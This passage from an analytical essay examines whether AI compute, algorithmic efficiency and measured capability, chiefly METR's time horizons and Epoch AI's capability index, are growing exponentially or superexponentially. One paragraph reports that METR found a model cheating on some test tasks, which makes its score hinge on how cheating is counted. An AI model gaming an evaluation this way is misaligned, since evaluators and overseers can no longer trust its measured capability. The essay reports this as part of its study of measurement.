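| 4 | 30 | 2-fold | 52 | 2.4-fold |
| 5 | 45 | 1.5-fold | 97 | 1.9-fold |
| 6 | 45 | None | 142 | 1.5-fold |

In year 5, sales rise by half and the stock nearly doubles. In year 6, sales don't grow, but the stock still rises by almost half.

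The example ignores chips that wear out, but this makes little difference at current growth rates. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of everything sold. The omission would matter much more if sales levelled off.

A short formula gives the conditions under which the stock's growth accelerates. Let *f* be the growth rate of sales, and let *g* be the growth rate of the stock, which equals sales per year divided by the stock. Then

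dg/dt = g(f − g)

The stock's growth rate rises only while sales are growing faster than the stock. In 2025 the stock tripled, but newly installed compute was only 2.7 times the previous year's, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The formula therefore implies that the stock's growth was slowing, and it did slow, to 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Much of this slowdown is a delayed effect of the surge in 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. In the example, the stock's growth would still have slowed from 3.1-fold to 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold if sales had kept growing 2.5-fold from year 3 onward.

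### Exponential growth since 2024

Sales since 2024 show no sign of superexponential growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that the capacity sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, which is a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot, bending downward if at all. The slight further slowdown that Epoch AI sees could be due to Nvidia's release schedule, because the company had begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

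A new generation of chips can also push a quarterly figure up. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which manufactures Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A forecaster would need data on several generations of chips to separate a change in the trend from effects like these.

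Older estimates differ from the October one largely because they start at different dates. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. In January 2026, it estimated that the capacity of all AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the whole surge. The surge raised the growth rate for about a year, and nothing comparable has followed. Comparing 2023 with the years since therefore shows a slowdown, even though these two estimates alone might suggest that growth was accelerating.

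A 2025 study covers a longer period for the largest individual machines. According to Epoch AI's summary, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, and the cost of buying one doubled every 13 months. Performance therefore grew 2.5-fold a year and cost grew 1.9-fold, so each dollar bought about a third more performance every year. Higher spending contributed about twice as much to the growth rate of performance as better value did.

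The performance of leading supercomputers grew at the same rate as chip sales have grown since 2024, though the supercomputer figures cover only record machines, while the sales figures cover the whole market. The record for the largest data center has risen faster since August 2024, doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Individual sites may be growing faster than before, but the data center series covers less than two years and starts with the launch of one unusually large site.

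### Counting chips by the agents they can run

A chip's calculations per second are a poor guide to how many AI agents it can run. A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. Suppose the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the memory can deliver 4,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can then read them 40 times a second, so it can write at most 40 tokens a second for a single user, no matter how fast it calculates.

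Serving many users together is more efficient, because they share each reading of the parameters. But an agent on a long task also builds up its own record of earlier steps, which takes up memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, explains that these long records strain the chips' fastest memory, and that data centers must move stored results between chips efficiently to reuse them. A chip with twice the calculating speed but the same memory and connections might therefore run few extra agents.

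To allow for this, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces the Inference Performance Index, which compares how well chips perform inference (running a trained model) by their memory and the communication between them as well as their calculating speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combines the index with sales data and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Total memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read from memory, has grown 4.1-fold a year across AI chips shipped since 2022, according to Epoch AI, which is closer to the growth in capacity to run agents.

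The October estimate of 2.5-fold growth counts quarterly chip sales, while the November estimate of 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity counts all chips sold so far and weights them differently, by how well they run agents. The gap between the two figures is therefore not evidence that growth in compute nearly doubled between October and November. Switching from sales to stock changes the factor only from 2.5 to 2.6. The new weighting raises it from 2.6 to 4.6, which is about 94% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

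One year of 4.6-fold growth isn't enough to tell whether agent capacity is growing superexponentially. Part of the growth may also be a one-off speed-up, since it comes largely from newer chips. Suppose there are 10 units of compute on old chips, and each unit can run one agent. Buyers then add 16 units on new chips, and each of these can run 2.25 agents. Compute grows 2.6-fold, from 10 to 26 units, and agent capacity grows 4.6-fold, from 10 to 46 agents. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year but the chips don't improve further, agent capacity grows only 3.0-fold the next year and 2.7-fold the year after. It would keep growing 4.6-fold only if each year's new chips were again much better at running agents than the previous ones.

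The choice of 8-bit calculations is a convention. Many chips do about twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones, so a company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can get almost twice as much work from the same hardware. H100-equivalents leave out this gain because they are based on 8-bit speed throughout.

### Owning chips and using them

Ownership and use give very different pictures of which companies have the most compute. Five large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly everything. Measured by what they use, however, Epoch AI puts OpenAI narrowly first among AI developers at the end of 2025:

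| AI developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI estimates that slightly less than half of that went to DeepMind, with the rest going to cloud customers and services such as recommendations. OpenAI's total is similarly uncertain because it could include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them would raise the total by around 25%, but OpenAI doesn't control these chips, though it earns money from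 them.

The compute a company can use is probably a better guide to what it can do this year than the compute it owns. Ownership matters more in a dispute, because the owner can refuse to renew a rental contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceXAI. The deal greatly increased the compute Anthropic could use without changing how much it owned.

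National figures have the same problem, since a country may contain data centers that foreign companies use. They can also miss chips altogether. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its data center capacity for several years. Its data centers could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then to 1.74 million, which is 17-fold growth in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. Computing capacity grew faster than electrical capacity because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

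The yearly growth factors, 3.7 and then 4.5, are too uncertain to distinguish steady growth from a slowdown or a speed-up. Even if the 2024 figure were exact, the 90% range for the end of 2025 would allow a factor anywhere from 3.2 to 5.7 for that year.

Anthropic has no comparable series, so forecasters have to estimate its capacity from its spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, threefold growth in spending produces about fourfold growth in capacity, which matches OpenAI's disclosures. The same calculation gives about fivefold growth for Anthropic. That is probably too high for 2026, because chip rental prices rose about 30% early in the year and Anthropic was buying capacity at short notice.

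OpenAI's compute and revenue therefore show roughly the same kind of growth. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, its revenue grew about tenfold and its capacity 17-fold, and there is no strong evidence that either growth rate was rising. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster in early 2026 than its compute plausibly could have, which suggests that the company was earning more from each chip.

### How long can they outgrow the industry?

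Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about the world's total. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and its share was nearly 15%.

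OpenAI's share of the world's compute had been smaller a year earlier, since its capacity was growing faster than the world's. A company's share matters for rivalry, but it can't rise forever. Epoch AI gives an example where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two companies would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

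Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute would then require spending to more than double every year, even with chips improving. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, the leading developers' compute would grow more slowly, though they could still make progress with better chips and methods.

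One use of compute inside a company can grow much faster than the company's total compute. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If such use began at 1% of a company's capacity and kept doubling monthly while capacity quadrupled each year, it would take up all the capacity in about eight months. Its growth would then have to slow, but the company would already have moved nearly all its compute to these agents, a change that data on its total capacity would not show.

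### When algorithms improve too

Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. In this example, a company's compute quadruples every year, while its algorithms improve twofold, then threefold, then 4.5-fold:

| Year | Growth in compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Growth rate of effective compute |
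|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold | 2.08 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 2.48 |
| 3 | 4-fold | 4.5-fold | 18-fold | 2.89 |

Effective compute grows superexponentially even though the hardware grows exponentially. Someone who counted only chips would miss the acceleration.

Slower hardware growth can also hide faster algorithmic progress. If growth in a company's compute slowed from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, its algorithmic progress would have to speed up from threefold to 4.8-fold a year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate.

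The two rates probably depend on each other. Companies test new algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. In 2024, most of the compute that OpenAI spent on research and development went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well. But AI systems that do research could make algorithms improve faster with a fixed number of chips, as in Ord's model of AI research.

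### How fast do algorithms improve?

Forecasters know much less about algorithms than about chips. They usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match an older model's score. If it needs a ninth as much after two years, algorithms have improved threefold a year. The result depends on the chosen score, and is sometimes infinite because no amount of compute would have brought the older algorithm up to the newer one's level. Companies also keep many of their improvements secret.

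The choice of score can matter a lot, as prices show. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These are continuous rates of 2.2 and 6.8 a year. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins rather than algorithms, but separating the causes would add further uncertainty.

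The first section gives two estimates of algorithmic progress, threefold and sixfold a year. Their yearly growth rates differ by 0.69, nearly as much as the acceleration in the example above.

As with other proxies, a constant error in the estimated rate wouldn't affect whether growth looks exponential or superexponential, but an error that changes over time could. If researchers switch from exam questions to long agent tasks partway through the record, the growth rate of effective compute could appear to rise only because the test changed.

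Algorithms are also harder than chips to assign to an actor. If a rival learns a method that doubles training efficiency, its effective compute doubles without any new chips, and neither customs records nor electricity use would reveal the increase.

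## Measured capability

Counting chips misses improvements in algorithms, which also affect what AI systems can do. Forecasters therefore also measure capability directly, by giving AI models tasks and scoring the results. If power means the ability to achieve goals, capability is closer to it than money or chips are, because an AI actor needs capability to turn money and chips into outcomes. For an AI system that owns nothing, capability is almost the only thing outsiders can measure.

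A capability score still leaves out much of what decides outcomes. A model that could run a firm's accounts has little power over them if the firm only lets it read them. A company that can run a million copies of a model can do far more than one that can run a thousand, even though the model's score is the same. Scores also leave out the money and factories a plan may need, and they usually leave out opponents. If an attacker's AI and a defender's AI improve equally, the attacker may be no more likely to succeed than before.

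These omissions can hide acceleration. If an actor's total work is the number of copies it runs multiplied by what each copy can do, the growth rates of these two factors add. Total work can then grow superexponentially while each copy's capability grows at a steady rate, because the number of copies grows by a rising percentage each year.

### How METR builds the time horizon

METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is probably the best-known measure of AI capability. METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then gives an AI model the tools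 to work on a computer, runs it six times on each task, and checks suspicious successes for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve that links a task's length to the model's chance of success. Ge and colleagues write out METR's formula, which is equivalent to

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.6. Its chance of success is then about 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on hundred-hour tasks.

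A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success on an individual two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's older tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

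The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A constant gap wouldn't affect whether growth is exponential or superexponential, and METR found roughly exponential trends in other fields too.

### How Epoch AI combines many tests

Single benchmarks go out of date quickly, because weak models score close to zero and strong ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many of them. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope *a*, and assumes that

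score/(1 − score) = e^(a(C − D))

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and *a* that together best reproduce all the known scores. In this example, ten points of capability triple the odds of a correct answer on either test:

| Model's capability | Score on a test of difficulty 130 | Score on a test of difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 10% |
| 140 | 75% | 25% |
| 150 | 90% | 50% |
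| 160 | 96% | 75% |

The harder test shows that progress hasn't slowed. It would seem to slow if measured only on the easier test, where equal gains in capability add less and less to the score. Epoch AI uses models evaluated on both tests to link the two, so it can compare models that have no test in common.

To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

As with chess ratings, steady gains on the index mean exponential growth in the odds of success. METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C. A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to a straight line on a logarithmic plot of the horizon, and an upward bend in either is a sign of superexponential growth. Because capability has no good y-axis, as argued earlier, "exponential" and "superexponential" here describe the measures and not necessarily capability itself.

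### Growth in the time horizon since 2019

In its original paper, from March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, and reports that the exponential fitted much better than either.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates. METR had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It kept the old results for the earliest models and retested 14 others.

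| Period, ending in late 2025 | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly factor, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

Recent growth is faster on the new tasks mainly because older models did worse on them and newer models did better. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better overall but probably has a slightly different mix of easy and hard tasks. The estimated acceleration therefore depends partly on which tasks METR added.

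Growth is faster the later the period starts, which looks like steady acceleration. The horizons of individual models show a less regular pattern:

| Model | Release | Horizon, new tasks | Yearly factor since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 5 minutes | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 24 |
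| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 9.4 |

The horizon hardly grew for a year, then jumped, then grew about 9-fold a year. A trend that starts in 2024 includes the whole jump, so its factor of 17 overstates how fast the horizon was growing by the end of 2025. The 9-fold rate is very uncertain. If the errors for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 were independent, METR's confidence intervals would allow growth from about 3-fold to 33-fold a year. The true range is somewhat narrower, because a quirk in the tasks tends to affect both models in the same direction.

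Growth seemed to speed up more smoothly on the old tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. On the new tasks, growth was fastest before 2025.

Part of the leap may also come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of this 2-to-30-minute range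 lies between the horizons of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 24-fold yearly growth between them probably exaggerates how much AI improved.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it is an average of one or two attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR may also have given harder tasks to better workers, a possible bias that the check couldn't cover. This would make long tasks seem shorter than they are, and because the bias would grow with task length, it would affect the doubling time.

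### One speed-up or a continuing one?

Epoch AI's index is a useful check on METR's result because it doesn't depend on human working times. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. GPT-5 came out less than 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 20 points higher, a gain that would have taken two and a half years at the earlier rate.

In April 2026, Epoch AI used the cross-validation method described earlier to find out what kind of acceleration this was. It fitted its eight curves to four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index based on several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code. One of the curves consisted of two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems step by step, and one for all other models.

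Progress had sped up on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics tests, and the separate lines gave the best predictions overall on these three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others had. For the time horizon, this means one exponential followed by a higher and steeper one. This one-off speed-up is not superexponential growth by either definition given earlier.

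The evidence for a one-off speed-up is weaker than the ranking suggests. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well on each measure, and Epoch AI says it can't determine the growth rate precisely. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose its candidates after reasoning models had done well, and cross-validation doesn't correct for that. Someone using the same method in early 2024 would have had no reason to include a separate line for models that didn't exist yet.

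WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line best predicted its results. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies haven't focused their training on such limits, which may explain the steady pace. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such problems. Epoch AI therefore warns that other abilities may not have accelerated as much. An actor's ability to win a negotiation or choose a good research project could be growing more slowly than its scores on these measures.

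### Four trends that fit the same data

METR first estimates each model's horizon and then draws a trend through the horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's results by estimating the horizons and the trend together, along with how much harder or easier each task is for AI than its length suggests. It tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating. Linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, so quadratic growth in ability makes the horizon's growth superexponential.

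All four fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. The table shows the average dates at which the horizon reaches one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals for the 125-year horizon.

| Shape of growth in ability | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power-law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
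| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | |

The linear and quadratic forecasts differ by ten months on when AI will reach a one-month horizon, and by more than two and a half years on when it will reach a 125-year horizon. The choice between exponential and superexponential growth therefore matters little for forecasting the one-month threshold, unless saturation is a serious possibility.

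The power law could have curved upward or downward, and its fitted exponent indicated superexponential growth, which is slight evidence against a slowdown. But this fit used only the newer data. A METR researcher replied that the best fits for the whole period since 2019 would probably be a straight line or a power law that bends upward only slightly. When the reanalysis added the older models, the data showed a visible kink that no smooth curve fit well.

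Estimates of the horizon's level can differ widely without changing whether its growth is exponential or superexponential. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, at 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length and about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task. The second figure is lower because unusually hard tasks reduce the success rate. At the reanalysis's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, this 22-fold difference shifts an exponential forecast by only about 19 months.

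### What happened to the S-curve

Claude Opus 4.6 has far exceeded the ceiling of the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026. Models released around the curve's steepest point had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve should level off at roughly 200 minutes.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower bound is more than one and a half times the S-curve's ceiling. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, starts at 8.5 hours.

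Their more detailed model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning, is harder to refute. In this model, the curve for basic ability is steepest on 21 November 2024 and the curve for reasoning on 6 June 2026. An S-curve's percentage growth rate has already halved by its steepest point, so the horizon should have been growing much more slowly by late 2026. METR's measurements in November 2026, described below, showed no such slowdown.

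Reasoning could still plateau later and at a higher level than estimated, but each time the estimate has to be raised, the data give less reason to expect a plateau soon.

### Must the horizon become infinite?

One argument that the time horizon must eventually grow superexponentially is that an AI system able to do everything people can would have no finite horizon. An exponential is finite on every date, so if such a system arrives on some definite date, the horizon must either outgrow every exponential before then or jump to infinity.

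The argument doesn't show when growth would become faster than exponential. The horizon could grow exponentially for almost ten more years, then become infinite within a few months. The argument also assumes that success at human level means an infinite horizon, which may not be true. People fail at many long projects, but METR takes its human times from successful attempts. A system that failed as often as people do could have a success rate below 50% on projects that most people don't finish, and its horizon would then be finite.

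Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group applies the argument in its timelines model, which includes a number for how much longer or shorter each doubling of the horizon takes than the one before. The table shows how much this number matters for a horizon that starts at 40 hours and takes 3.6 months to double the first time, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

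| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time from 40 hours to 125 years |
|---|---|
| 10% longer | 7.0 years |
| The same | 3.8 years |
| 10% shorter | 2.2 years |

If each doubling kept taking 10% less time, the horizon would become infinite after three years. METR estimates that changing this setting alone can move the model's predicted date for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

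The numbers support METR's remark, mentioned earlier, that there is little data on how sharply the growth rate will change. A 10% change in a doubling time of 3.6 months is 11 days, but the 95% interval for METR's doubling time since 2023 is 54 days wide, from 107 to 161 days. Forecasters who use a value below 1 are therefore relying much more on the argument for it than on past measurements.

In the discussion of coordinate singularities, Ord objected that an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on tasks like the ones in the test. In a simple model, an AI system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is e^(−λt), so its 50% horizon is 0.693/λ. Halving the mistake rate doubles the horizon, which is infinite only when the rate is zero. A system with an infinite horizon on software tasks need not be fully general, even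 if full generality requires an infinite horizon.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR points out that a three-year horizon could mean doing a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or doing it alone. None of its tasks at the time involved several exchanges with a person, so the test couldn't distinguish the two.

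### When models outgrow the test

METR can measure a model's horizon accurately only if it has many tasks that are too hard for the model and many that are easy enough. By 2026 it was running out of hard ones. It measured Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long.

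Adding more long tasks won't help much unless METR also knows how long they take people. In January, METR reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had used estimates for the rest. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high, recent models will seem to have improved faster than they did. METR says this could have caused error in the acceleration measured in 2025.

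When a model nears the limit of what a test can measure, the choice of scoring rule can determine whether growth looks exponential or superexponential. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the test tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives about 71 hours, according to Metavert.

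Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours seven months earlier. Compared with that, 11.3 hours would mean growth of about 4-fold a year, a marked slowdown, and 71 hours would mean nearly 100-fold a year, a huge acceleration. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

### The measurements of late 2026

METR released new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the results include much longer tasks and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. The time horizon (the length of task AI can finish, measured by how long it takes people) was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about 10-fold a year. Most of the human task times in the new results are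 estimates.

This result is a rough test of the trends METR published in January. Starting from about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the trend since 2019 predicts 18 hours a year later, the one since 2023 predicts 34, and the one since 2024 predicts 85. A working week is about 40 hours. The seven-month doubling time is clearly out of date, but GPT-6 Astra's result doesn't show which of the two faster trends is right. The model came out some time before METR published the figure, and the new tasks may not be comparable with the old ones.

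Forecasts that assumed only the long-run trend were too low. In January, Cotra calculated that this trend would give a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her own median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a one in five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* was right about the current rate but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large fraction of spending on compute. The November figures do not show a slowdown yet.

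The yearly factor of about 10 is also close to the 9.4 measured between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 in 2025. The time horizon therefore seems to have grown roughly exponentially since early 2025, at a much higher rate than before 2024. This fits Epoch AI's two separate lines better than a curve that keeps bending upward, though the uncertainties are large enough to allow a mild bend.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points to a second speed-up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data on models, training and research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

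Doubling the pace on Epoch AI's index would mean going from about 15 points a year to about 30, after an earlier rise from 8 to 15. Two speed-ups of this size within two years would be better evidence of superexponential growth than anything in METR's public time horizons. AI doing AI research is also the mechanism that Ord's equations require.

The evidence is hard to check, however. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the pace before or after it, but says that unreleased models rule this out. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. If the earlier part of the record includes only released models, adding unreleased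 ones at the end would by itself make the trend steeper.

METR's public time horizons don't show that the pace of growth has doubled. If it had doubled since 2025, the horizon would have gone from growing about 9-fold a year to about 80-fold, but the reported doubling time corresponds to about 10-fold. The two results could both be right, because a trend fitted over several years can hide a change in its last few months, and one company's unreleased models may be improving faster than the public ones.

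The length of task that AI models can do without first writing out their reasoning is also well ahead of forecast. In a study using data up to April 2026, one team predicted that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, already gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for that model. The team can't be confident of this estimate because the model is so close to the top of the test. The result could be a jump or the start of faster growth.

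AI time horizons are shorter in data from real work than in extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two using data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

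Naam finds that the gap is widening, whereas a constant gap would leave the growth class unchanged. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. If that continues, AI's usefulness at work will grow more slowly than the METR horizon. Usefulness could still grow exponentially, but four months of data can't show whether it does.

Performance on tests of judgment also lags behind. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own researchers, and staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on real tasks from its own work met its standard for employees, including the two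 with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

There are still too few judgment tasks, and their scores are too coarse, to calculate a growth rate. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress on an ordinal scale, so the underlying growth could be linear, exponential or superexponential.
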